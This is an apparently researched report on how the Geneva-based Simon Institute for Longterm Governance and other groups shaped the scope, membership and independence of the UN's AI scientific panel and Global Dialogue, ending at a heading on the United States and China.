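# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

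## The institute and the origin of the two UN bodies

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a non-profit think tank in Geneva that works on international cooperation over frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems. In 2025 it advised diplomats while the United Nations designed two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the panel) has 40 experts who assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting of governments and others, such as companies, researchers and civil society groups.

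UN member states promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. It is usually called the modalities resolution because UN diplomats call a body's working arrangements its "modalities".

The institute was one of many organisations that tried to shape the panel and the Dialogue, but it invented neither. It did much of its work in training sessions and private conversations.

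### Founders, money and the turn to AI

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer announced the institute in March 2021. They had met as students of international relations in 2014, and a year later they founded a Geneva group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how money and time can do the most good. *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) gives their starting point as longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations deserves serious weight today and that preventing global catastrophes is therefore urgent. Like-minded organisations mostly worked on national policy in the United States and Britain. The founders wanted to work on international policy, and Geneva hosts diplomatic missions from almost every country. They named the institute after Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who studied how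 people make decisions with limited mental resources.

Their first projects were a table-top exercise on pandemic preparedness for diplomats dealing with the Biological Weapons Convention, a network of international civil servants, and a set of working papers. AI was not a particular focus of these projects. The founders wrote that they did not plan to make policy recommendations or run advocacy campaigns "in the foreseeable future". They thought drawing attention too early could backfire, and they preferred to build trust through personal contacts and other organisations' projects. They gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, to produce signs of impact, after which their board would judge whether they had succeeded.

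Around the end of that trial period, the institute narrowed its work to AI governance and began to publish recommendations. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a Digital Watch profile that reads much like the institute's own copy, says the focus narrowed because the staff recognised AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time", a reason that would have applied equally in 2021.

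*The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a paper the Simon Institute sent to the UN in 2023, gives a fuller account. Over the preceding six months, the institute's staff had held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, national delegates, companies, international civil servants and civil society groups. AI governance emerged from those discussions as something the compact should address. The institute used ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as its example of the technology. It seems to have turned to AI both because of a conviction about the technology and because there was still room to raise the subject in a UN negotiation.

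The institute's largest known donors share its concern with catastrophic risk. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications on behalf of donors, lists several grants from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn: $381,000 in the first half of 2022, $364,000 in 2024, $400,000 in 2025, and separate entries of $143,000 and $138,000 for 2026. The biggest grant came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, which recommended $1,461,194 over two years under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* dates that grant to April 2024.

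These grants total about $3.7 million. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave theirs for general support, so the institute is free to choose its own positions. Open Philanthropy's grant came a year after the institute turned to AI and can hardly explain that change. Still, a diplomat weighing the institute's advice would want to know that its main backers think advanced AI could be catastrophic.

### What the institute asked of the compact

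The 2023 paper dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems on which developers build products such as ChatGPT. The institute read what other organisations had submitted by the end of January and chose the subject to complement those submissions.

The Simon Institute's argument started from how developers make AI systems. They train a model with more and more computing power rather than designing its abilities one by one, and nobody can predict which new abilities will appear. Even the engineers cannot explain how the finished model reaches its conclusions. The institute argued that bias, surveillance, misinformation and a future loss of human control all get worse when developers are unaccountable and nobody can inspect a model's inner workings, even though these look like separate problems with separate constituencies. People who disagree about which harm matters most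 could therefore support the same remedies.

The institute proposed four principles for the compact: support for tools that make models interpretable, a balance between expertise and democratic input, accountability for developers, and "risk-informed development", which means planning for AI's dangers and its benefits to poorer countries together. It then asked for four actions:

- **Training and expertise.** Scholarships would bring experts from low- and middle-income countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and the UN would hire people to forecast AI's abilities and harms.
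- **Auditing.** A multilateral forum would coordinate independent auditors of advanced AI, on the model of a forum for nuclear regulators at the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- **Incident reports.** Governments and companies would report AI failures to a common standard and share them publicly, and human rights bodies would take up the cause of whistleblowers.
- **Safety standards.** Standard-setting organisations would write rules that work together across countries while leaving room for different values and legal systems.

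These requests did not include a scientific panel or a yearly dialogue. The institute only briefly mentioned a UN board of AI experts, which it wanted to supplement with citizens' assemblies. Other people were proposing an expert panel in the same year, which matters for any claim about the institute's influence. In October 2023, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues called for a body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed organisation that assesses climate research for governments, in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Their group included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

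Other organisations also took up the subject in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk organisation, gathered the views of 25 organisations for a joint submission to the compact. In September, a United Nations University paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), argued that foundation models should be the central concern of the UN's AI work.

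### From the advisory body to the compact

Within the UN, both bodies originated with the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres created it in 2023, following an idea in his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) recounts that the panel and the dialogue were two of the advisory body's final recommendations, and that member states then wrote both into the compact.

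The dates complicate that account slightly. The advisory body published its final report in September 2024, the month governments adopted the compact. But the compact's zero draft, the first full text put up for negotiation, had appeared in April. According to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, it already contained a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The advisers had been at work since the previous year, so their ideas could easily have reached the drafters before the final report came out. Either way, both proposals were in the draft before the institute commented on it.

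The institute's comments ran to seven pages. Sebastian Schmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, summarised them on 27 April, in what he called an imperfect summary. By his account the institute approved of much of the text. It liked the draft's precision, its willingness to propose four new entities or mechanisms, and its effort to strengthen existing institutions and avoid overlap with them. It also found four gaps:

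- The draft treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted it to separate narrow systems from advanced ones, so that governments could take precautions over the most powerful models while sharing the benefits of AI widely.
- It set no red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable.
- It did not acknowledge how much the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain.
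- It was silent on where and how countries would actually make decisions about AI.

The last of these is the most interesting because the draft already provided for a yearly dialogue, which the institute apparently did not count as a place where governments make decisions. The institute's focus had also shifted since its 2023 paper, which was mostly a list of useful programmes. In its 2024 response, it asked about thresholds and decision-making power, which governments guard much more closely.

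In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. This committed governments to a multidisciplinary, independent panel within the UN and a dialogue alongside it. They left most of the details for a separate negotiation.

### The 2025 negotiation

Two ambassadors led that negotiation as co-facilitators, the UN's term for diplomats who hold consultations, draft a text and look for a version that every government can accept. They were Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain. The sequence was short by UN standards:

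- **November 2024:** the president of the General Assembly, Philemon Yang, appoints the co-facilitators.
- **17 January 2025:** they hold their first consultation with member states.
- **18 and 19 February:** they consult outside stakeholders on the first day and member states on the second.
- **28 February:** they circulate an elements paper, an outline of the main points raised so far.
- **19 March:** they issue the zero draft of the modalities resolution.
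- **Spring and summer:** member states work through readings of the text. Talks are still going on in May.
- **26 August:** the General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 by consensus.

The co-facilitators consulted widely. Participants ranged from Google and Microsoft to 123 member states, according to *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, an Envoy magazine profile based on an interview with Gómez Hernández. The co-facilitators also received written advice. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, wanted the panel to include experts with "pro-innovation" views. ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, drew on a study of AI governance from a human rights perspective. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025) gave an academic view of both bodies in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*.

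More followed once there was a zero draft to respond to. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) went through it clause by clause and proposed edits. In May, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) built on the same draft in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* to suggest their own design for the panel, drawing on lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change.

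### The institute's part, and how much of it shows

Like most of those organisations, the institute sent a document, but it put much of its effort into working directly with diplomats. It gave a three-part series of briefings to missions in Geneva and courses on AI governance to missions in New York, in English and French. Its staff demonstrated AI systems live and explained topics such as compute governance, the idea of regulating AI through the computing power it needs. According to Digital Watch, the institute's work on the panel and the dialogue included workshops to support the negotiation, recommendations on the design of both bodies, and a report on structural considerations for them. The institute also advised individual policymakers in private.

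Officials needed the teaching. In *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026), the institute's co-founder said that most UN member states have no tradition of working on the governance of advanced technology. An official new to the subject has to learn what a frontier model is before judging how forty experts should assess one. Whoever teaches that official has some influence over which questions seem important, even without recommending any clauses.

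Until September 2025, the institute's priority was a panel that could quickly build consensus on new AI capabilities and risks, with support from both the United States and China, according to *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a Luma event page for a visit to San Francisco. The institute was also exploring projects to improve mediation between the two countries.

On the same page, the institute describes itself as "well-respected among international organizations and diplomats for its neutral facilitation". The page is promotional, written for potential allies, and parts of it fit awkwardly with that description. Further down, the institute argues that the West needs a two-pronged approach "to keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check", and says export controls have helped. Stauffer's emphasis was different when he spoke to Xiao, a researcher at a centre hosted by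 Fudan University in Shanghai. He described earlier initiatives such as the British AI safety summits as driven largely by the Global North, and UN-led efforts as more legitimate and representative. The two positions are compatible, since both lead to a call for more diplomacy between rivals, but readers in Washington and Beijing might each hesitate to call the institute neutral.

There is little outside evidence about the institute's role. Schmidt called the 2024 response excellent, but he was writing on a forum of the effective altruism movement, from which the institute came. Envoy gives the Spanish co-facilitator's side of the 2025 talks at some length without mentioning the institute, but this proves little because a general-interest profile has no particular reason to name a small think tank. The institute itself says only that it "supported actors working on" the compact, the panel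 and the dialogue, without saying what that support achieved.

The institute's method is part of the difficulty. In 2021 Stauffer and Seifert wrote that they had supporters inside the UN, the European Union and the United States whose jobs prevented them from associating publicly with other organisations. Advisers who depend on such relationships cannot easily ask their contacts to vouch for them publicly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted in August 2024 that there had also been little public discussion of international scientific agreement on AI's risks, even as governments pursued "quiet diplomacy".

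The rest of the difficulty comes from consensus. When the General Assembly adopts a text without a vote, the co-facilitators have adjusted it until no government objects strongly enough to block it. A phrase may survive because an adviser argued well for it, because twenty delegations wanted it anyway, or because it was vague enough to bother nobody, and the finished resolution doesn't show which. Good proposals also disappear when a single important government dislikes them, so a recommendation's failure is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) made influence harder to trace from an early stage, because it combined the points emerging from the consultations into one outline when several organisations were already asking for similar things.

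Stronger evidence of the institute's influence would be a proposal that it published first, that no one else was making, and that was added between drafts. There is no such evidence for the existence of the two bodies, since both were in the compact's zero draft before the institute responded to it. The institute had a better chance of influence in 2025, when governments had to decide who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what they would be allowed to say.

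## Deciding the panel's scope, membership and independence

The modalities resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out in about two pages what governments decided about the panel's subject matter, members, safeguards, reports and secretariat.

The institute made its own recommendations on the panel in 2025, but the texts were not accessible at the time of writing, so its position on each choice is unknown. Its people contributed to two related proposals. Stauffer and Seifert co-wrote the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper with many others. Morse and colleagues thank Kevin Kohler for feedback on their design for the panel, which came from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, lists Kohler as a technology policy specialist at the institute. Neither proposal counts as the institute's,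 because co-writing a paper or commenting on a draft doesn't commit an employer.

### What the panel may study

A scientific panel could concentrate on the dangers of the most capable systems or cover AI as a whole. In 2023, Suleyman and his co-authors proposed a panel on AI safety. A narrow remit lets a small group study its subject in depth, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that a report meant to appeal to every audience would have to cover so many topics that it could lose coherence. It suggested several complementary efforts, with governments most involved in the UN's report.

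One argument for a broad scope is political. Most countries have no company building frontier models, and their governments have more immediate reasons to care about jobs, access to computing power or systems that work badly in local languages. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wanted the panel to study effects on human rights, the economy, politics and the environment, including harm to groups such as Indigenous people, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey*.

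Morse and colleagues proposed four permanent working groups to try to satisfy both camps. One would assess the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, including malicious use and loss of human control, and might propose thresholds for judging them. The others would cover AI's effects on economies and societies, access to the technology, and its use for the UN's development goals. Safety specialists would then have a working group of their own within a panel that offered something to every government.

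Governments gave the panel a broad scope but did not include the four groups. The panel assesses "the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence" and sets up working groups as it sees fit. It can give frontier risks a large share of its attention, but it is not required to give them any.

The United Nations elements paper of February 2025 included assessments of AI's capabilities, "horizon scanning" of future developments and early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The final resolution omits all three and confines the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The ICC, the business federation, wanted a clear statement that the panel would do no new research, and the adopted wording comes close to one. This restriction makes early warning harder, because researchers may need months to study a new system and publish their findings. The United Nations' *FAQ*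 on the panel nevertheless calls it an "early-warning system".

Governments tightened the exclusion of military AI as the talks went on. The co-facilitators' second, third and fourth revisions are all titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025). In the second revision, "non-military domain" described only the compact. By the third, it covered the resolution itself. The fourth revision and the adopted text limited the activities of both the panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain.

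The drafts give no reasons for this, but it's easy to guess why governments would keep an international panel away from their armed forces. The exclusion leaves a large grey area. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both a company's security team and a military hacking unit. The resolution contains no test for when research on such a model becomes research on military AI, so the panel will have to decide that itself.

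### From sixty seats to forty

The method for choosing members changed in almost every draft, and each change moved power between governments and the Secretary-General.

| Text (2025) | Members | Who chooses them | Nominations and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | 20 experts and 40 advisers | The Secretary-General appoints the experts; the General Assembly elects the advisers | Governments, stakeholders and an expert network may nominate experts |
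| First revision, May | 40 | A committee of 20: governments elect half, the Secretary-General appoints half | Governments nominate candidates for their half of the committee |
| Second revision, June | 40 | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list"; the Assembly appoints | "Due consideration" for nominations by governments and others |
| Third revision, June | 40 | As before, without the word "closed" | Same clause; at most two members per nationality; no UN employees |
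| Fourth revision, July | 40 | As before | No clause on governments' nominations; at most two members per affiliation |
| Resolution, August | 40 | As before | "Due consideration" for governments' nominations; at most two members per nationality or affiliation |

The co-facilitators' zero draft put 20 experts in charge of choosing research topics, setting up working groups and overseeing everything the panel published. The 40 advisers, divided equally among the UN's regional groups, would only contribute to that work. Governments would have elected the advisers but not the experts. The ICC liked the small expert committee because it could keep up with the technology, but asked how people would become candidates for the advisory committee, which the draft left unclear.

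The first revision merged the committees. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes an Independent Appointment Committee that would pick all 40 members, so governments would no longer elect anyone to the panel directly. Although this change seems to favor independence, the same draft also created a "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. Governments would probably have more influence through this permanent channel to the scientists than through occasional elections to a subordinate committee.

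About three weeks later the co-facilitators removed the appointment committee and the plenary from the draft. Under the revised draft, the Secretary-General would issue an open call, compare applicants against criteria and send the Assembly a "closed list" of 40 names. The term suggests that governments would have had to accept or reject the names as a package. The next draft dropped the word "closed", but the adopted text still gives governments no procedure for replacing individual names.

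The remaining dispute was over how the Secretary-General should treat nominations. The second and third revisions required him to give due consideration to nominations from governments and from others. The United Nations draft of July replaced that duty with a reference to candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development". The text the Assembly adopted included both, but limited "due consideration" to "nominations from Member States". Someone reopened the point in the last six weeks to restore governments' nominations, but no public draft shows who.

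The limits on membership changed too. The July draft capped the number of members from the same company, university or other institution, but not the number from the same country, so ten Americans from ten institutions could have served together. The final text also limits each nationality to two members, so the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries.

By August, governments had lost their elected advisers, their half of the appointment committee and their plenary. They kept a formal vote on the whole list and a right to have their nominations considered. In that sense the panel became more independent of governments, but it also became much more dependent on the Secretary-General, who would have appointed 20 of 60 members under the zero draft and now proposes all 40. He must publish his criteria, but he doesn't have to publish a shortlist or explain his choices, and the resolution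 has no equivalent of the selection committee in the elements paper. A Secretary-General also needs the goodwill of powerful governments, which can lobby him in private more easily than they could win an election in the Assembly.

The resolution also dropped a plan to keep the experts from all leaving at once, though this loss attracted less attention. The zero draft would have given the first experts two-year terms and later members three-year terms, renewable once. The resolution gives everyone a single three-year term and doesn't mention renewal, so the whole panel could be replaced at the same time.

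### How much say governments should have

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says the bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and a larger one in nominating experts. He says richer states "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Oweke was on one side of this dispute, and the richer states might describe their motives differently.

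The developing countries' case is about legitimacy. Governments are more likely to use findings from a body that reflects their circumstances and answers questions they have asked. Choosing members only for academic distinction would also favour countries with rich universities and large AI companies. A government in Africa or Latin America that had no say over the panel might reasonably see it as another group of experts from elsewhere telling it what matters.

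The opposing concern is that scientists who answer to governments will soften findings that embarrass those governments. Many governments finance, buy or promote AI, so they have a stake in what the panel finds. Oweke himself partly agrees, writing that too much government involvement damages credibility, but that complete isolation makes the science irrelevant to policy.

Both sides had the IPCC in mind. Stauffer likened the panel to it in his interview with Xiao, and United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that the comparison is common. Both bodies have the basic task of assessing existing research for governments without telling them what to do, but the role of governments in the two is very different.

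At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure. Governments help decide which questions the scientists will examine. The scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, and governments review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it. But an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Approval could be even harder for AI, whose effects the Carnegie Endowment judged harder to measure than climate change and more entangled with national strategic interests.

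The AI panel has no plenary, and governments don't approve its findings. Its co-chairs answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and these sessions are nearly all that remains of the Plenary on AI. The panel must also write its own rules of procedure. It can work faster and more freely this way, but no government has endorsed its findings.

Morse and colleagues proposed something in between. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would sit under an advisory council of 40 states elected by the General Assembly. The council would approve the experts from a slate drawn up by the Secretary-General. It would also approve the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take two thirds of the council. They took the structure from existing bodies. At the International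 Civil Aviation Organization, a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission, and 35 states govern the International Atomic Energy Agency.

This would stop a single government from blocking a report, which is a danger when approval requires consensus. Its weakness is that 27 governments could vote to rewrite a scientific finding. The experts' version would stand unless they did, but scientists who know that a political majority can amend their text may start writing what they expect that majority to accept.

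The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment connected with the British AI safety summit of 2023, offered a milder precedent. Nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD advise its chair on the content, so governments are heard but do not vote on the text. A similar group might have met much of what the developing countries wanted, though richer states that objected to any channel for government input would presumably have objected to this one.

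Governments did keep one strong form of control, the power to review the panel and the dialogue. The zero draft scheduled a review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027. Under the resolution, the Assembly may then decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference" of both bodies. The scientists can publish what they like, but they know that the governments they write about may soon decide whether the panel continues in its present form.

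### Keeping companies at a distance

Oweke recalls wide agreement that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, which fund much of AI research and have more reason to pay for commercial applications than for studies of social harm. People disagreed about how separate the panel should be from these companies.

The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted to exclude all "industry-backed stakeholders" from the panel. Under its proposal, the panel could still consult companies, subject to strict rules on conflicts of interest, and its funding arrangements would prevent donors from influencing its agenda. The ICC wanted industry scientists included, arguing that many advances in AI come from private laboratories and that a panel without their scientists would know less about its subject. CCIA, the technology industry group, also wanted members who could speak for the wider economy.

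Morse and colleagues take a middle position, with different rules for each body. Their expert committee would exclude current employees of companies and governments, as well as consultants who earn significant sums from either, but would admit former employees. Up to three people with industry ties could join each working group of 15 to 20. Companies and civil society groups would each have an advisory council, and either council could add a footnote to the annual report if its members were unanimous. This seems the most sensible of the proposals because it gets information from the people who have it without letting them write the conclusions.

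Governments settled for requiring candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", and members to keep their declarations up to date. Disclosure was compulsory in the zero draft, but the second revision only "encourages" it. The United Nations draft of late June made it compulsory again, but dropped a phrase that had extended the duty to "potential and perceived" conflicts.

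Disclosure only helps if somebody acts on it, but the resolution doesn't say who examines the declarations, what would disqualify a candidate or when a member must stay out of a discussion. It also doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations. The cap on affiliations limits any one company to two seats but doesn't limit the industry's total. Oweke counts four of the first 40 members with primary jobs at large American technology companies.

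### What the panel publishes, and how often

The IPCC's timetable was never realistic for AI, because a report that took six years would describe systems nobody used any more. The elements paper called for an assessment at least once a year, with specialised briefs in between. Morse and colleagues proposed a fuller schedule. Each of their four groups would publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics, and the expert committee would combine this material into an annual report. Drafts would be public as soon as the working group had approved them. This is a heavy workload for people who, as Morse and colleagues acknowledge, would also have full-time jobs.

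The Assembly settled on one annual summary report, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". In the zero draft the annual report was a minimum, one item among other "timely and responsive outputs". In the resolution the panel's assessments "amount to" a single yearly report, which reads more like a maximum. The UN explains the provision more broadly, describing the briefs as separate publications on topics the panel chooses. Under that reading the panel can respond to a sudden development without waiting for the next report. But Oweke points out that long cycles allow extensive review, and that the briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

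The requirement that the report be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" matters more than the timetable. The panel could report that outside testers had found dangerous abilities that developers' own tests missed. It could also compare what licensing has achieved in other industries, but it could not tell governments to license AI developers.

The Global Digital Justice Forum had wanted the panel to make policy recommendations. It feared that governments would use the panel and the Global Dialogue to delay or dilute regulation, since a government can always say it is waiting for the next report. The first revision of the draft resolution required only that the panel's report be policy-relevant. The co-facilitators added "non-prescriptive" in the second, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records.

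The co-facilitators also removed the plenary and the appointment committee in that draft. Governments that can't edit a report have good reason to insist that it contain no instructions. Giving no instructions also strengthens the scientists' case for being allowed to work without government interference. It is unclear whether the co-facilitators offered one change in exchange for the other, but they ended up with both.

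### Who runs the secretariat

Forty part-time experts scattered across the world would depend heavily on a secretariat, which has no vote but arranges meetings, prepares documents and often knows the procedures better than the members do. The zero draft named three parts of the UN system to draw on for this support: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. Naming them would have made clear who was responsible. Morse and colleagues were content to have the digital office screen applicants, citing its success with the earlier High-level Advisory Body.

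Many governments were warier. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the digital office and wanted the UN to provide only administrative help, leaving the panel's methods and content to the experts. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and he describes them lobbying delegations for wording that would strengthen them and weaken others.

The co-facilitators removed all three names in the second revision. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General arranges support by drawing on "United Nations system-wide capacities", including a working group of the many UN agencies active in AI. This left the choice to the Secretary-General rather than governments. According to the UN's FAQ, the digital office now coordinates the secretariat, with members from ITU and UNESCO, so all three bodies named in the zero draft are involved. The FAQ also says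 that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work.

The panel must also work "within existing resources", which means the resolution provided no new money. Governments, foundations and companies may contribute voluntarily, for instance to pay for travel from developing countries, and the UN must make these contributions public. An AI company can therefore help fund the panel that assesses its products.

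## Designing the Global Dialogue and its link to the panel

The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so somebody else has to decide how to respond to its findings. The dialogue is the obvious place for governments to do that, but in 2025 they designed it for discussion and gave it almost no means of reaching decisions.

### What the resolution fixed

Under the modalities resolution, governments and "all relevant stakeholders" meet to discuss international cooperation and share what has worked. The UN General Assembly tied these discussions to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. It listed seven topics: safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, AI's effects on society, compatibility between countries' rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software, data and models.

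The dialogue takes place every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Each session has a plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which commits no one because governments don't have to approve it.

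The co-chairs of the 2027 session must hold consultations to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as an input to a review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the only part of the design that requires governments to agree on anything. Companies and civil society can contribute ideas, but the consultations are between governments.

The only formal link between the two bodies is that the panel presents its annual report at the dialogue. Morse and colleagues had suggested publishing the report to coincide with the dialogue, and governments adopted roughly that. They didn't require anyone to respond to the report, and they didn't give the dialogue a way to commission work from the panel.

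### The institute's interests and a plan from New York

It is unclear what the institute recommended for the dialogue, or whether it answered the UN's 2026 call for written input, but its earlier work shows its priorities. In January 2023, according to Digital Watch, it held a workshop that discussed technical standards as a way to harmonise technology governance. In a paper that year, it called for coordinated audits and shared incident reports. In 2024 it criticised the draft compact for not specifying where countries would make decisions about AI, and the resolution mostly left this unspecified too.

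Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, tried to fill it. They work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and in January 2026 they proposed that governments use the first two sessions to build a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". This would be one negotiated framework with six annexes:

- To manage risks, governments would agree on a common way of testing frontier models and a declaration on AI and the integrity of public information.
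- To spread the benefits, they would share computing power, data and skills, and adopt guidelines for their own use of AI.
- To align rules, they would set up a mechanism for comparing and recognising each other's regulations, and consider options for coordinating the many organisations that work on AI.

The plans for testing and shared documentation resemble the institute's 2023 requests, but such ideas were common by 2026, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the institute's influence.

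Camelli and de Mooij also wanted much more from the panel. It would supply briefs on safety thresholds, testing methods and fair access to computing power, and governments would base their thematic discussions on them. It would then help write the testing framework. This would give the scientists a real part in the diplomacy. But the panel they describe, which defines evaluation protocols and recommends benchmarks, fits badly with the resolution, under which the panel summarises existing research and may not prescribe policy.

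The plan's 24-month timetable was also a problem, because even counted from the resolution's adoption in August 2025, it runs past the second session in May 2027. For the first session, however, they asked governments only to settle the outline and leave the drafting for later. They thought delegates might speak more candidly because nothing was under negotiation.

### Choosing an agenda, a product and a place

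Two days is very little time for seven topics. GPD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), which the digital rights organisation wrote with five partners, warned against creating "another diffuse forum". But a narrow agenda would have disappointed either governments or most of the other participants. Of the groups that made more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN's consultations, only governments put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online, a technology news site.

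The United Nations kept all seven topics and grouped them into four clusters: AI's opportunities and implications; bridging divides; safe systems and compatible rules; and human rights, transparency and oversight.

People also disagreed about what a successful session would produce. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed definitions of red lines, which the institute had also found missing from the draft compact. CCIA (2026), the technology industry group, would have considered the session a success if companies took part on an equal footing with governments and the dialogue complemented other work on AI. A co-chairs' summary can satisfy CCIA's criteria much more easily than the Global South Alliance's request.

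The dialogue was attached to existing events partly because governments gave it no new budget. The Geneva session took place alongside AI for Good, a summit run by the ITU. Camelli and de Mooij saw a risk in this, because AI for Good exists to showcase what the technology might do, while the dialogue should test those hopes against political reality.

The other worry was that the dialogue would duplicate existing work. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. The OECD (2026), whose AI principles many governments use, wanted the dialogue to build on such efforts. A United Nations planning note proposed that it connect them. That is a sensible role for a forum with no budget or powers, but it leaves the harder decisions to other organisations.

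### Geneva, July 2026

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first session on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, their summary puts attendance at over 3,000 people, with 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and at least 1,000 non-governmental or international organisations. Other accounts give higher figures, such as *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), which reports over 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

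The organisers combined speeches with discussion. Ministers read national statements in a plenary that continued on the second day. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, shows that their priorities differed widely. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". Germany's minister wanted developers to build in safety from the start and announced a national institute to evaluate advanced systems.

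The thematic sessions went into more detail, although one panel on safety had only 25 minutes for five speakers. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, also an automatic transcript, Yoichi Iida of the Japanese government said that officials comparing two voluntary frameworks for AI developers, one from the G7 and one from Southeast Asia, had found far more similarities than gaps.

Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys explained why such comparisons can mislead. He said that "transparency" in one international standard means that people can understand how a model works, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping system logs and other evidence. When his company tried to use AI to match up the rules, it found that it had to go through the individual requirements behind the shared terms. Diplomats could learn more from this example than from another general call for compatible rules.

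Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the safety discussion, proposed work to do before the 2027 session: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that different countries can use, and tests in many languages. These proposals are more practical than most of what ministers said in the plenary, and they overlap with what the institute had wanted from the compact.

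Speakers often drew on the panel's preliminary report, which its co-chairs had presented on the opening day. The Costa Rican speaker cited the American and Chinese shares of the world's largest computing clusters, about 75% and 15%, and argued that whoever has the most computing power also has more influence over which risks get measured. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, used the panel's account of AI systems that change over time to argue for more adaptive rules.

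But the report came too late to shape the agenda. The panel released it about a week before the session, and the UN had proposed the four clusters by May. Delegates seem to have used it mainly for evidence to support their own arguments. Some of it was already familiar. For example, the Costa Rican speaker cited the panel's figure that 118 countries have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance, a figure Camelli and de Mooij trace to the UN advisory body's 2024 report.

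### The United States and China

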